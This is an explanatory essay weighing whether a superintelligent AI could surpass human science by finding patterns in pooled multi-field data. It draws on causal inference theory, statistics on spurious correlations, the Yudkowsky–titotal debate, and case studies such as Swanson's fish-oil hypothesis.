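# Whether superintelligent AI could outdo human science by finding patterns in the pooled data of many fields

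## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Some researchers and AI companies expect that a capable enough artificial intelligence (AI) will make profound scientific discoveries by searching the combined data and literature of all the sciences. Scientists have collected far more than any one of them can read, and nearly all of them work within one field. A machine would not have these limits. Critics answer that much of the data is unreliable or goes out of date, so equations based on it need constant revision, and that finding a pattern is a small part of making a discovery.

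The larger versions of the claim concern a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual task, including scientific research. None exists, so all the evidence comes from weaker systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Some writers use the word more loosely. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economist Noah Smith applies it to existing systems because, he argues, they combine roughly human reasoning with a computer's speed and memory.

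### The hope

Pooled data means measurements, databases and papers from several fields that one system can use at once. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), Pushmeet Kohli, who runs the science programme at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, argues that pooling suits machines because human training is deep and narrow. He says hardly anyone is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, whereas an AI can draw on both and make connections a specialist would miss.

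Smith gives an economist's reason for expecting the same thing. As knowledge grows, each new scientist needs longer to reach the frontier of one subject, and few have time to do the same in a second. A reader quoted in Noahpinion gives the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Andrew Wiles did the hard work, but it relied on Gerhard Frey's observation that a counterexample to the theorem would yield an unusual elliptic curve, of a kind that a conjecture from another part of mathematics ruled out. Such connections are rare and productive, and finding one requires knowledge of both subjects.

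Shirley Ho's argument in *Building an AI Polymath* (2026) starts from the observation that "Nature does not obey disciplinary boundaries". She gives the example of a planet, which orbital mechanics, atmospheric chemistry and the physics of radiation each describe only in part. Ho, an astrophysicist who founded the research group Polymathic AI, wants a foundation model (a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks) for the natural sciences as a whole. She would train it on readings from telescopes, medical imagers and temperature sensors, because she doubts that the scientific literature alone is enough for real discoveries. She cites Newton as a precedent, because his equations cover both a falling apple and the planets.

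Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made the most sweeping version of the claim. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he conjectured that any pattern in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm". "Classical" here means running on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one, and "efficiently" means roughly that the computing time stays manageable as the problem grows. He later explained in the conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that things that last in nature, such as a planet's orbit or the behaviour of a cell, have a stable structure, which a neural network should be able to learn. A protein could in principle take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to try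 one by one, but a program that has learned which shapes are plausible needs to examine only a tiny fraction of them.

Even if the conjecture is true, the hope could still fail, because a system can't learn even a learnable pattern without the necessary data. Hassabis himself picks problems that have an enormous space of possible answers, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Many scientific questions lack at least one of these.

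Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, made an earlier version of these arguments in *The End of Theory* (2008). He claimed that the huge amount of stored data was making the usual method of science obsolete. People would no longer need to form a hypothesis, model it and test it, because computers could find the patterns. "Correlation is enough", he wrote. His best example was the geneticist J. Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from the ocean and the air and inferred thousands of unknown species from sequences unlike any on file, while learning almost nothing about the organisms. Within three days, a blogger at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy replied in *The End of Theory?* (2008) that the essay was a new low point for *Wired*. Anderson's successors want more than he did. Ho wants her model to explain its predictions and to handle causes, so an objection that defeats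 Anderson's argument may not defeat hers.

### Patterns, causes, equations and laws

In a seaside town, ice cream sales and drownings rise and fall together. This is a pattern, a regularity in data that may or may not reflect a cause or hold elsewhere. Ice cream would be a cause of drowning if closing the kiosks, and changing nothing else, prevented drownings, but it would not. Hot weather sends people both to the kiosks and into the sea, which makes it a confounder, a hidden factor that produces a correlation between two things neither of which causes the other.

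The example also shows how pooling data can help. The kiosks have the sales figures and the coroner has the records of deaths, but neither set includes temperatures. Adding the weather service's data lets the town's analysts identify heat as the confounder. This would have been much harder if nobody had recorded the temperature.

Suppose now that one of them fits a formula to the town's monthly figures and gets, with invented numbers,

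D = 1 + 0.002 × S

where D is the number of drownings and S the number of ice creams sold. This is a fitted equation: its author chose its constants to match a particular body of data. In a month with 2,000 sales it gives five drownings, and let us say that five is right. Then the kiosks double their prices and sales fall to 1,000. The equation now gives three drownings, although as many people swim as before and five still drown. The town has undergone a distribution shift, a change in the world or in the way people measure it, after which the data no longer resemble those behind the model. The analyst has to fit the constants again, and again when the town hires lifeguards.

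A law, in this sense, is an equation that keeps holding under conditions far from those in which someone found it. One example is Archimedes' principle, by which water pushes a submerged body upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water displaced. It holds both in a bath and in the Dead Sea. A law need not be exact everywhere. Newton's account of motion fails at the scale of atoms, but engineers still use it to steer spacecraft.

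### The opposing case

An AI working from the pooled data of many fields would face the analyst's trouble many times over, partly because of errors in the data. A miscalibrated instrument or a wrong unit changes the constants of any equation fitted to the readings, and a system that joins two data sets ends up with the errors of both. Ho grants much of this, writing that each instrument and simulation has its own output format and that interpreting the numbers usually takes an expert in the field. She would therefore attach a record of the instrument, its calibration and the physical assumptions to every data set.

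Change is the other source, and good record-keeping does not fix it. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from people's web searches, went wrong for this reason. Climate research is a harder case. *The Algorithmic Planet* (Michalak and Platt, 2026) describes climate modelling as a continual round of refinement, calibration and checking against observations. It lists sparse data and nonstationary systems (those whose statistical behaviour changes over time) among the things that make a problem ill suited to current AI. Climate scientists still debate how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, partly because nobody can double it on a second Earth and keep everything else the same.

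The objection about constant rework is strongest where predictions take a long time to check. In weather forecasting, as Michalak and Platt observe, tomorrow's weather shows whether today's forecast was right, so a forecaster can find and repair a bad equation quickly. A projection for 2070 can't be checked in time for a correction to be useful. The objection also applies far more to fitted equations than to laws. An AI that found the stable law underlying a set of drifting records would end the rework, and Hassabis's remark about stable structure amounts to a bet that such laws can be found.

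Critics also hold that a pattern is not yet knowledge. James Manyika, a senior Google executive who edited the journal issue in which the essays by Kohli and Ho appeared, explains this using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The lowest rung is association, which covers questions such as whether more people drown in weeks when more ice cream sells. The next is intervention, such as asking what would happen to drownings if the council banned ice cream. The top rung is counterfactuals, such as whether a particular swimmer would have lived if the ice cream kiosk had been shut that day. Manyika (2026) writes in *Introductory Notes* that current deep learning is mostly on the lowest rung, while science needs the upper two. He also reports the physicist Max Tegmark's stricter view that if a model forecasts the planets' positions almost perfectly but cannot arrive at Kepler's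 laws, it belongs to engineering and not to physics.

Leading AI researchers disagree about whether more data and computing will be enough for a system to learn causal mechanisms. In Manyika's account, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic believes that current architectures, made large enough, will master the causal mechanisms of biology simply by observing enough biological data. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, thinks that a scientific AI must interact with the world to find new laws. Pooled data may be enough if Amodei is right, but if Sutton is right, a superintelligence limited to that data would be badly handicapped, however clever it was.

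### Four conditions

The claim that a superintelligence could outdo human science by finding patterns in pooled data needs four things to be true:

1. Data that people have already collected still contain important undiscovered patterns.
2. Combining fields yields discoveries that a separate search of each field would not.
3. The data are sound enough, and the world they describe stable enough, for the patterns to hold up.
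4. The main limit on progress is a shortage of insight, and not of new measurements.

The town's records show why each is necessary. If they contain only what every lifeguard knows, that hot weather fills the beach, a more intelligent reader has nothing new to find. If the sales figures add nothing once the temperature is known, there was no point in combining them with the other records. If the coroner's clerk entered deaths under the date of the inquest, the match with the weather is spurious or lost. And if the question is why strong swimmers drown off one particular beach, and nobody has measured the currents there, someone has to go and measure them.

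The advocates treat some of these questions as open. Ho calls the gain from combining fields a hypothesis and says that researchers still have to work out how to measure it. Hassabis addresses the need for new measurements in an interview transcript from the newsletter A Letter a Day. He says that output can be verified in mathematics and coding, but that in the natural sciences a predicted compound or a prediction about physics may need an experimental test, which will take longer.

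If each of the four conditions had an 80 percent chance of holding, and they were independent, the whole claim would have about a 41 percent chance of being true. The conditions are probably not independent, and each can hold in one science and fail in another, so the figure only illustrates how quickly the probability falls when a claim depends on several plausible assumptions. AI could still be useful to science if a condition failed. If measurement is the bottleneck, for example, an AI might help by designing better experiments, but that is a different claim from the one about patterns in existing data.

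### Two meanings of "outperform humanity"

People who say AI will outperform human science may mean that it will make more discoveries per year. Ho writes that many in her field want breakthroughs at hundreds or millions of times the present rate. Hassabis predicts a more modest gain over the next decade, with human experts supplying the conjectures and AI tools making those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient.

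Or they may mean that AI will make discoveries that people could never make. Kohli asks what will happen when our tools uncover "truths we struggle to grasp", and Manyika describes an argument by James Evans and Eamon Duede that AI may produce advances that work although nobody can explain them. People may still be able to understand a discovery they could not have made, such as a proof that no person would have thought of but that a person can follow line by line. At the other extreme, a formula in five hundred variables might forecast the town's drownings perfectly without explaining why they happen, which Tegmark's standard would count as engineering.

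A speed or collective superintelligence would most naturally make more discoveries per year, while a quality superintelligence would most naturally make discoveries beyond human reach. The distinction blurs at the extreme, since work that would take humanity ten thousand years is out of reach for practical purposes. Testing a claim about rates requires a fair way to count discoveries. The number of papers is a poor measure, as Smith reports that publications are way up and that much of the new material seems to be low-quality "slop". It is harder still to establish that a discovery was beyond human reach, because nobody can show that people would never have made it.

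### How much different kinds of evidence weigh

In a backtest, a system sees only data from before a certain date, and examiners score it on what scientists found later. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis proposes training an AI on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His verdict on existing systems in early 2026 was "clearly no". A pass would be impressive, but backtests can overstate a system's ability for two reasons. Information about the answers can reach the model during training, which is known as leakage, and the examiners choose questions that they already know to have good answers. Prospective validation avoids both problems by testing a prediction with a new experiment done after the prediction was made. General relativity had such a test in 1919, when astronomers measured the bending of starlight during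 an eclipse. A company's announcement is the weakest evidence until outsiders have checked it, since the company chooses which successes to publish and usually has something to sell. Manyika himself concedes that announced advances have included false claims and simulated breakthroughs that did not match reality. Kohli's essay mixes several kinds of evidence. He reports that some proposals from Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates hypotheses from the literature, were tested in laboratories, which is prospective validation, but he calls the results "promising" without saying how many failed. His statement that AI will have enabled dozens of Nobel-level breakthroughs within five years is a forecast by someone who builds the systems.

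A superintelligence can presumably do anything that present AI systems can. But a present system's failure is evidence of a superintelligence's limits only if the cause lies outside the system, for example if nobody has made the measurement needed to answer the question.

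## What statistics allows anyone to infer from pooled data

Statistical theory is a good place to look for limits that lie outside the reasoner, because its theorems apply to any reasoner, however intelligent. Some of the supposed obstacles are weak. For example, critics of data mining often bring up chance correlations, but a stricter test and a moderately larger sample can largely filter these out. Hidden causes are a much harder problem, because two different accounts of the world can predict exactly the same records, and then nobody can choose between them by studying the records more closely.

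### Chance correlations

Suppose an AI pools records on 10,000 variables, from rainfall to enzyme levels, and compares each with every other. That makes 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million pairs. Suppose 500 of the pairs are truly related and the AI has enough data to detect 80 percent of them, or 400. It reports a pair whenever p, the probability that two unrelated variables would show a correlation at least that strong by chance, is below 0.001. About 50,000 unrelated pairs, one in a thousand, will also meet that threshold, so fewer than 1 percent of the reported relationships will be real. The same arithmetic applies to many of the papers that researchers mass-produce from public health surveys.

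The obvious reply is to demand stronger evidence. If the AI reports only pairs with p below one in a billion, the expected number of false findings drops from 50,000 to 0.05, and about nineteen such searches in twenty would produce none at all. The price is a larger sample. To detect 80 percent of the pairs whose true correlation is r, the AI needs roughly this many observations:

n = 3 + ((z + 0.84) / artanh r)²

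Here z is the number of standard errors from zero that a result must reach to pass the threshold, and adding 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation. The function artanh (the inverse hyperbolic tangent) hardly changes a small correlation. At a threshold of 0.001, z is 3.29, and detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 1,700 observations. At one in a billion, z is 6.11 and the sample rises to about 4,800. The sample less than triples when the threshold becomes a million times stricter, because the tail of a bell curve thins out extremely fast. Even with a million variables, which form 500 billion pairs, about 6,800 observations would be enough to detect the same correlation while keeping the expected number of false findings at 0.05.

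Weak effects take far more observations to detect, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.01 takes about 480,000 observations at the strict threshold, and sometimes that many don't exist. There are only about 200 countries, for example, and with 200 observations the AI has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least about 0.46. The formula also assumes that the observations are independent, which neighbouring countries are not.

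A strict significance threshold does not protect against confounders. The p-value only measures how easily chance could produce a correlation, and ice cream sales correlate with drownings because both rise in hot weather. A larger sample therefore makes that correlation more likely to pass the threshold.

Shared measurement error has the same effect. Suppose a laboratory measures two unrelated substances in each blood sample, and the machine's error pushes both readings up or down together. If the error has a spread one-third as large as the true variation in each substance, the readings will have a correlation of 0.1. With 4,800 samples, the AI would probably confirm this correlation at odds of a billion to one. More samples from that machine would only make the mistake look more certain. A few hundred readings of one substance on a different machine might begin to expose it, so pooling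 can help if another laboratory happens to have made those readings.

### Ramsey theory and large databases

Calude and Longo (2016) gave a mathematical reply to Chris Anderson's slogan that correlation is enough. In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, they argued that a large enough database must contain correlations simply because of its size, and that most of these are spurious.

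The proof starts from a fact about strings of 0s and 1s. The string 01100110 contains no three identical characters that are evenly spaced, but adding either a 0 or a 1 to the end creates such a trio. All 512 strings of nine characters contain one. Van der Waerden's theorem generalizes this from three characters to any chosen number, which will appear, identical and evenly spaced, in every long enough string.

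The mathematician Frank Ramsey proved a similar theorem about groups. Among any six people at a party, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. This is because any one guest either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three of them. If she knows three, then either two of those three know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with her, or all three are strangers to one another. The same argument works if the three are strangers to her. Calude and Longo treat a correlation in a database as a group of this sort. On that definition, a large enough database must contain a correlation of any chosen size, even if its entries came from coin tosses.

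"The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data" calls a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. It treats a string of data as random if no shorter program can reproduce it. At most about one string in 2ᵐ can be shortened by m bits, so nearly all long strings are random in this sense. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of correlations in big data are spurious, and that too much information behaves like very little.

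The theorems are sound, but they don't fully support the inference drawn from them. Statisticians compute a correlation over whole columns of data, and in coin-toss data it shrinks towards zero as rows are added. Adding rows reduces the number of false correlations, although adding columns increases it. The patterns that the theorems guarantee are also tiny. In a trillion coin tosses, the expected number of evenly spaced runs of 80 identical results is about 0.01, so no theorem can guarantee one. An AI would lose very little by ignoring patterns that cover only 80 entries in a trillion.

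The step to "most correlations" also treats every possible database as equally likely, but real databases are nothing like typical strings. Calude and Longo report that good compression programs shorten files by about 13.6 percent on average, and they calculate that a random string of 2,048 bits has less than one chance in 10⁸² of shrinking that much. Data that shrink that much therefore almost certainly contain some structure, though a confounder or a faulty instrument may have produced it. Their argument does show that finding a regularity in a huge database is not enough reason to believe it. The usual remedy is to check the pattern on fresh data, where a coincidence that arose only from the database's size has no reason to recur. Calude and Longo conclude that data mining can enrich the scientific method but not replace it.

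Another of their arguments concerns prediction by analogy with the past. If 100 balls are divided between two urns, and every second one ball chosen at random moves to the other urn, the average wait until every ball is back in the urn where it started is about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, some three trillion times the age of the universe. An AI that made forecasts by looking up the last time things stood exactly as they do now would almost never find a precedent in a system with many parts, however large its archive. But someone who knows the rule for moving the balls can predict without a precedent that each urn will soon hold about fifty, so an AI intelligent enough to find the rule could overcome this obstacle.

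### Simpson's paradox

Pooling can reverse a pattern that is present in every one of the sources. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In these invented figures, two hospitals combine their records on a drug:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (mild cases) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Hospital B (severe cases) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
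| Both together | 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

Patients do better with the drug in both hospitals, but much worse with it in the combined records. Hospital B takes the severe cases and gives most of them the drug, so combining the records mainly compares very sick people with mildly sick ones.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, give the standard correction, the adjustment formula:

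P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over all values of z

Here x is the treatment, y is recovery and z is the hospital, and do(x) means somebody sets the treatment instead of observing who got it. Each hospital has half of the 2,000 patients, so the recovery rate is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 50, or 72.5 percent, with the drug and 65 percent without it. The raw comparison is wrong because it gives Hospital B nine-tenths of the weight in one column and one-tenth in the other.

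The same numbers could instead come from a single trial that assigns 2,000 patients at random to the drug or to no drug, with the two rows showing patients who have normal and high blood pressure a week later. In that case, the drug has raised most patients' blood pressure, and the bottom row correctly shows that it cuts the recovery rate from 85 to 54.5 percent. Splitting the patients by blood pressure would hide this harm, which is why Bareinboim and Pearl's criterion forbids adjusting for anything the treatment affects.

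The table alone can't show which of the two explanations is correct, so a superintelligence that saw only an unlabelled z would have to guess. A medical student could choose correctly after learning that one column recorded admissions and the other a later reading.

### What observation cannot settle

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020) that this difficulty is general. Their result concerns Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. In one of their examples, half of a group of patients received a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recovered. It would be natural to conclude that the treatment does nothing.

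Exactly the same records could also come from a treatment that saves some patients. In that case, half of all patients recover with or without the treatment, a quarter die either way, and a quarter recover only if they get it. The doctors happen to treat everyone who would die either way, half of those who would recover either way, and nobody whom the treatment would save. Treating everyone would raise recovery from 50 to 75 percent.

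A randomised trial would separate these two readings, but trials leave other questions open. If half the patients recover in both arms of a trial, the treatment may make no difference to anyone, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took the treatment and died would certainly have died without it in the first case, and would certainly have lived without it in the second. Repeating the trial cannot show which case is true, however many times it is done.

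The causal hierarchy theorem shows that such cases are the norm. Associations never determine all the effects of interventions, and the results of every possible experiment almost never determine all the counterfactuals. "Almost never" here means that the probability of an exception is zero for a causal system drawn at random from any smooth distribution. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of computing or data closes this gap, so the limit would apply to a superintelligence too.

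Despite the theorem, researchers can learn causes from observations if they add assumptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that they sometimes justify these assumptions with background or expert knowledge. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the whole subject as requiring assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. One common assumption, faithfulness, rules out exact coincidences, such as doctors' choices perfectly cancelling a treatment's benefit. A superintelligence that preferred simple explanations would probably reject that reading of the hospital records, and would usually be right.

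Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't always help. For example, two accounts might explain the activity of three genes, X, Z and Y. In the first, X is active half the time, Z copies X with 10 percent errors, and Y copies Z with 10 percent errors. In the second, Y is active half the time and the copying runs from Y to Z to X, with the same error rate. Both accounts predict identical records, and neither is simpler. But if a biologist forces X on, Y will be active 82 percent of the time in the first account and 50 percent in the second. Records of timing could show which account is right. So could a biochemist's database showing that the protein made by X binds to the DNA of Z. This is one way pooling fields could help, since one field's measurements can supply an assumption that another field lacks.

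Dario Amodei hopes that observation will be enough for biology. The theorem implies that passive records would be enough only if the models also had sound assumptions. But biology's archives also include many drug trials and gene-disabling experiments, and a model that uses their results is learning from interventions that other people made.

### Combining sources that differ

Experiments in an archive usually come from some other population than the one in question. Bareinboim and Pearl worked out when their results carry over. Suppose that in a trial in one city, 80 percent of young patients and 40 percent of old ones recover on a treatment. Three-quarters of the trial's patients are young, so the overall rate is 70 percent. Doctors in another city, where only a quarter of patients are young, can use what Bareinboim and Pearl call a transport formula:

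P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over all values of z

The asterisk marks the new city, and z is now age. The answer is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40, or 50 percent.

The derivation begins by splitting the new city's unknown result by age, which is always legitimate:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x))

The trial's recovery rate for each age group can then replace the new city's rate if the cities differ in no other way that affects recovery. Finally, P*(z | do(x)) becomes P*(z), the age mix in the new city's ordinary records, because a treatment does not change anyone's age. Each replacement requires a causal assumption that no one can derive from the data alone.

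A different assumption can give a different formula. Suppose the records contain language skills instead of age, and the two cities have the same age mix and differ only in how well people of a given age read. The trial's 70 percent then carries over unchanged, and reweighting by language skills would introduce an error. If an unmeasured factor affects both z and recovery, the doctors may have no valid formula, however many patients they add.

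Bareinboim and Pearl report a complete solution for problems of this type. Given a diagram of what affects what and where the populations differ, an algorithm either produces a valid formula or shows that none exists, however large the samples. Bareinboim (2025) describes a similar inference engine that takes a question, a causal model and a collection of data sets, and determines whether the model and data are enough to compute the answer. A superintelligence could presumably run this check for millions of questions, using every archive it had.

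Their results also give some support to pooling. Several limited experiments can together yield a sound estimate that no smaller subset of them could. Experiments on one variable can also answer questions about another. For example, researchers cannot directly set a person's cholesterol level, but they can assign diets at random. Under suitable assumptions, including that diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, the trial shows how cholesterol affects heart disease. These results prove that combining sources can produce new knowledge, but the sources in these cases share variables and a common question, which data from distant fields may not.

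The difficulty is getting the diagram. Bareinboim and Pearl say that nobody can justify carrying a result from one population to another without knowing how the two differ. Their analysis also leaves out measurement error. The review *Data integration in causal inference* finds that most methods for combining sources assume some form of exchangeability, meaning roughly that people in different sources would respond alike once the analyst has adjusted for recorded differences. It recommends routinely checking how much the answer changes if that assumption is false. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* makes clear that reweighting also requires someone to have measured the relevant variables in the target population.

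These methods cannot correct every bias. In studies of job training, people who end up with higher incomes report their earnings more often. Bareinboim and Pearl show that when both the treatment and the outcome affect who appears in the data, no method can recover the true effect without stronger assumptions. A scientific literature in which journals prefer positive results has much the same problem, and reading all of it does not remove the bias.

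### How much a perfect reasoner could infer from an apple

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *That Alien Message* (2008) that intelligence can extract far more from data. In his story, the stars begin to flicker in a code, and a civilisation full of Einsteins receives about four million bits over six weeks. Its scientists eventually work out that the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and later frames let them infer the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used what he saw very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the leading one.

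He accepts that one extra bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a formal method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more initial weight, and updates them all on the evidence. He argues that human science falls far short of this ideal.

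A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied, agreeing that the laws of physics are short enough to write down easily and that a first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. One uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds over seven million bits, while a page of equations takes a few tens of thousands, so there are plenty of bits. But they help only if they bear on the question. Titotal points out that once an AI knows that the apple falls with constant acceleration, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

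The webcam's footage of falling apples shows no detectable attraction between the apples themselves. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. Titotal's figure for the resulting acceleration is about ten times too small, apparently because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass. At the corrected acceleration, each apple would still move only about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on it billions of times harder than the other apple pulls. To measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a massive ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

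The frames also fit many rival theories. The floor might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen mass about 25 orders of magnitude larger than anything in view, and a reasoner who favours simplicity will not readily assume one. (The spaceship is a more interesting rival than titotal allows, since Einstein began from the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same.) General relativity is even harder to infer. It takes longer to state than Newton's theory, and for an apple near the ground their predictions differ by something like one part in a billion, so the webcam footage can't justify the extra complexity. Noise can similarly hide the right formula when a computer searches measurements for equations.

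Titotal also tricked readers by using computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass. The code behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a mind that confidently deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Part of the disagreement is over wording. Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would give general relativity a decent probability, and on that reading titotal's argument is stronger. If Yudkowsky means only that the theory would be on the AI's list, he is right, but the video of the apple has little to do with it, since Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory before it sees any data. It also needs infinite computing power, as Yudkowsky says. His own story fits titotal's case rather well. In it, brilliant people study the first frame for years and still have two rival theories.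 The second frame eliminates one of them, and the third forces a major revision of the equations.

Titotal concedes that no real AI would be confined to a few frames, and a system with access to pooled data would have centuries of astronomy. Yudkowsky's complaint about wasted evidence has more force in that case. Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was drifting in a way that Newton's theory did not explain, and the discrepancy went unexplained for 56 years until Einstein accounted for it. A better reasoner might have needed much less time. But it could not have used measurements of the bending of starlight, because nobody had any until the eclipse of 1919.

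## Tests of whether combining fields yields discoveries

Theory shows that combining sources can produce new knowledge, but not how often it does. Researchers have tested this by searching published papers, since the 1980s, for connections that nobody had noticed and, more recently, by training models on data from several fields at once. The literature searches have produced some good hypotheses, but the search programs' best scores mostly measure how well they predict what scientists will study next. The models have mostly been trained on closely related fields, and it is usually unclear whether they improved because the data was more varied or just because there was more of it.

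### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in whom cold makes the small arteries of the fingers clamp shut. He was not a physician and had done no experiments, but he had found two sets of medical articles that each contained half of the argument, written by people who apparently did not read each other's work. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* traces to him the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge", which means facts that are in print but that nobody has put together.

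The method links a treatment, A, to a disease, C, through something they have in common, B. For Raynaud's syndrome it works like this:

1. Search the articles on C for anything unusual about the patients. According to *EpiphaNet*, a few reports described blood that was thicker than normal and red cells that did not bend easily. These are the B terms.
2. Search for the B terms in articles that do not mention Raynaud's. Some titles reported that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible, so fish oil is A.
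3. Check that nobody has linked A to C. If nobody has, the link is a new hypothesis.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* gives platelet clumping as another B term. Clumping is high in Raynaud's patients, and an acid in fish oil reduces it.

Such an argument is suggestive, but its conclusion does not follow. Aspirin lowers fever, and people with flu have a fever, but aspirin does not cure flu. Thick blood might likewise be an effect of Raynaud's, or the two might share a common cause. In either case, thinning the blood would not relieve the symptoms in the fingers.

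Doctors at Albany Medical College soon ran a trial, described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without an underlying disease. Of the 11 primary patients on fish oil who had an attack in the first test, five had none at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. The paper gives p = 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for groups this small, gives about 0.16 on the same counts.

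Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took a preliminary report of the trial as support for his main point, that such pairs of literatures can yield new knowledge. Later evidence is weaker. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) covered three trials of essential fatty acids, the family that includes the active ingredients of fish oil, and found no significant difference for any of the nutritional supplements it examined. It also rated most of the trials it reviewed as poor quality, so nobody has firmly ruled out an effect. Showalter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary therapies for patients with systemic sclerosis*, still listed essential fatty acids as a possible help in systemic sclerosis, a common cause of secondary Raynaud's, but noted the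 lack of large randomised trials. More than two decades after Swanson made the connection in a library, it was still unclear whether he was right.

It is also uncertain how much searching Swanson did. An "open" search starts from a disease and works outward to an unknown treatment, as in the steps above, while a "closed" search starts with both the disease and a treatment and looks for links between them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* states that Swanson did not use an open search for fish oil or for his later hypothesis that magnesium helps migraine. The paper also reports open searches run by computer, which ranked candidates by how many intermediate terms they shared with the disease. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A more refined statistical measure moved them down to 1,512th and 458th.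 Some of the thousand candidates ranked above fish oil may be better treatments, but there are too many to test them all in patients.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why these lists are so long. Suppose medicine has 20,000 terms and the literature links each one to 200 others at random. Two terms will then share, on average, 200 × 200 / 20,000 = 2 intermediates, and about 86 percent of all pairs will share at least one. With chains from A to C so easy to find, the hard part is choosing among them. An AI that understood the physiology might choose much better than a program that counts shared terms, which is a reason not to treat these rankings as a limit on what a superintelligence could do.

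### Predicting what scientists will study

One success like Swanson's could be luck, but a backtest can check many predictions at once. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues ran one on a program that nobody had taught any chemistry (*Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, 2019). They collected about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 and trained a small neural network to guess, from each word, which other words appear near it. The network represents each word by 200 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. It could then complete analogies with about 50 percent accuracy. For example, it filled in "antiferromagnetic" for "the alloy NiFe is to ferromagnetic as IrMn is to what?"

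Tshitoyan and colleagues then looked for thermoelectrics, materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. Some compounds had numbers close to those of the word "thermoelectric" although no abstract had mentioned the two together, and the researchers predicted that these compounds would be thermoelectrics. The approach is much like Swanson's method with a great many B terms. The compound CsAgGa₂Se₄ ranked third because it tends to appear near words such as "chalcogenide" and "optoelectronic", which also tend to appear near "thermoelectric".

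The backtest used 18 versions of the program, each trained on abstracts from before a different year between 2001 and 2018, and took the top 50 predictions from each. Within five years, scientists studied these materials as thermoelectrics about eight times as often as materials chosen at random from those not yet studied. The advantage fell to three times when the random choices all had a bandgap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need and that a chemist would look for anyway. One of the top five predictions from abstracts up to the end of 2008 was CuGaTe₂, which its discoverers published in 2012 and which is now among the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers suggested two of the others eight or nine years after the program would first have listed them. Nobody had studied the last two, which contain expensive or toxic elements.

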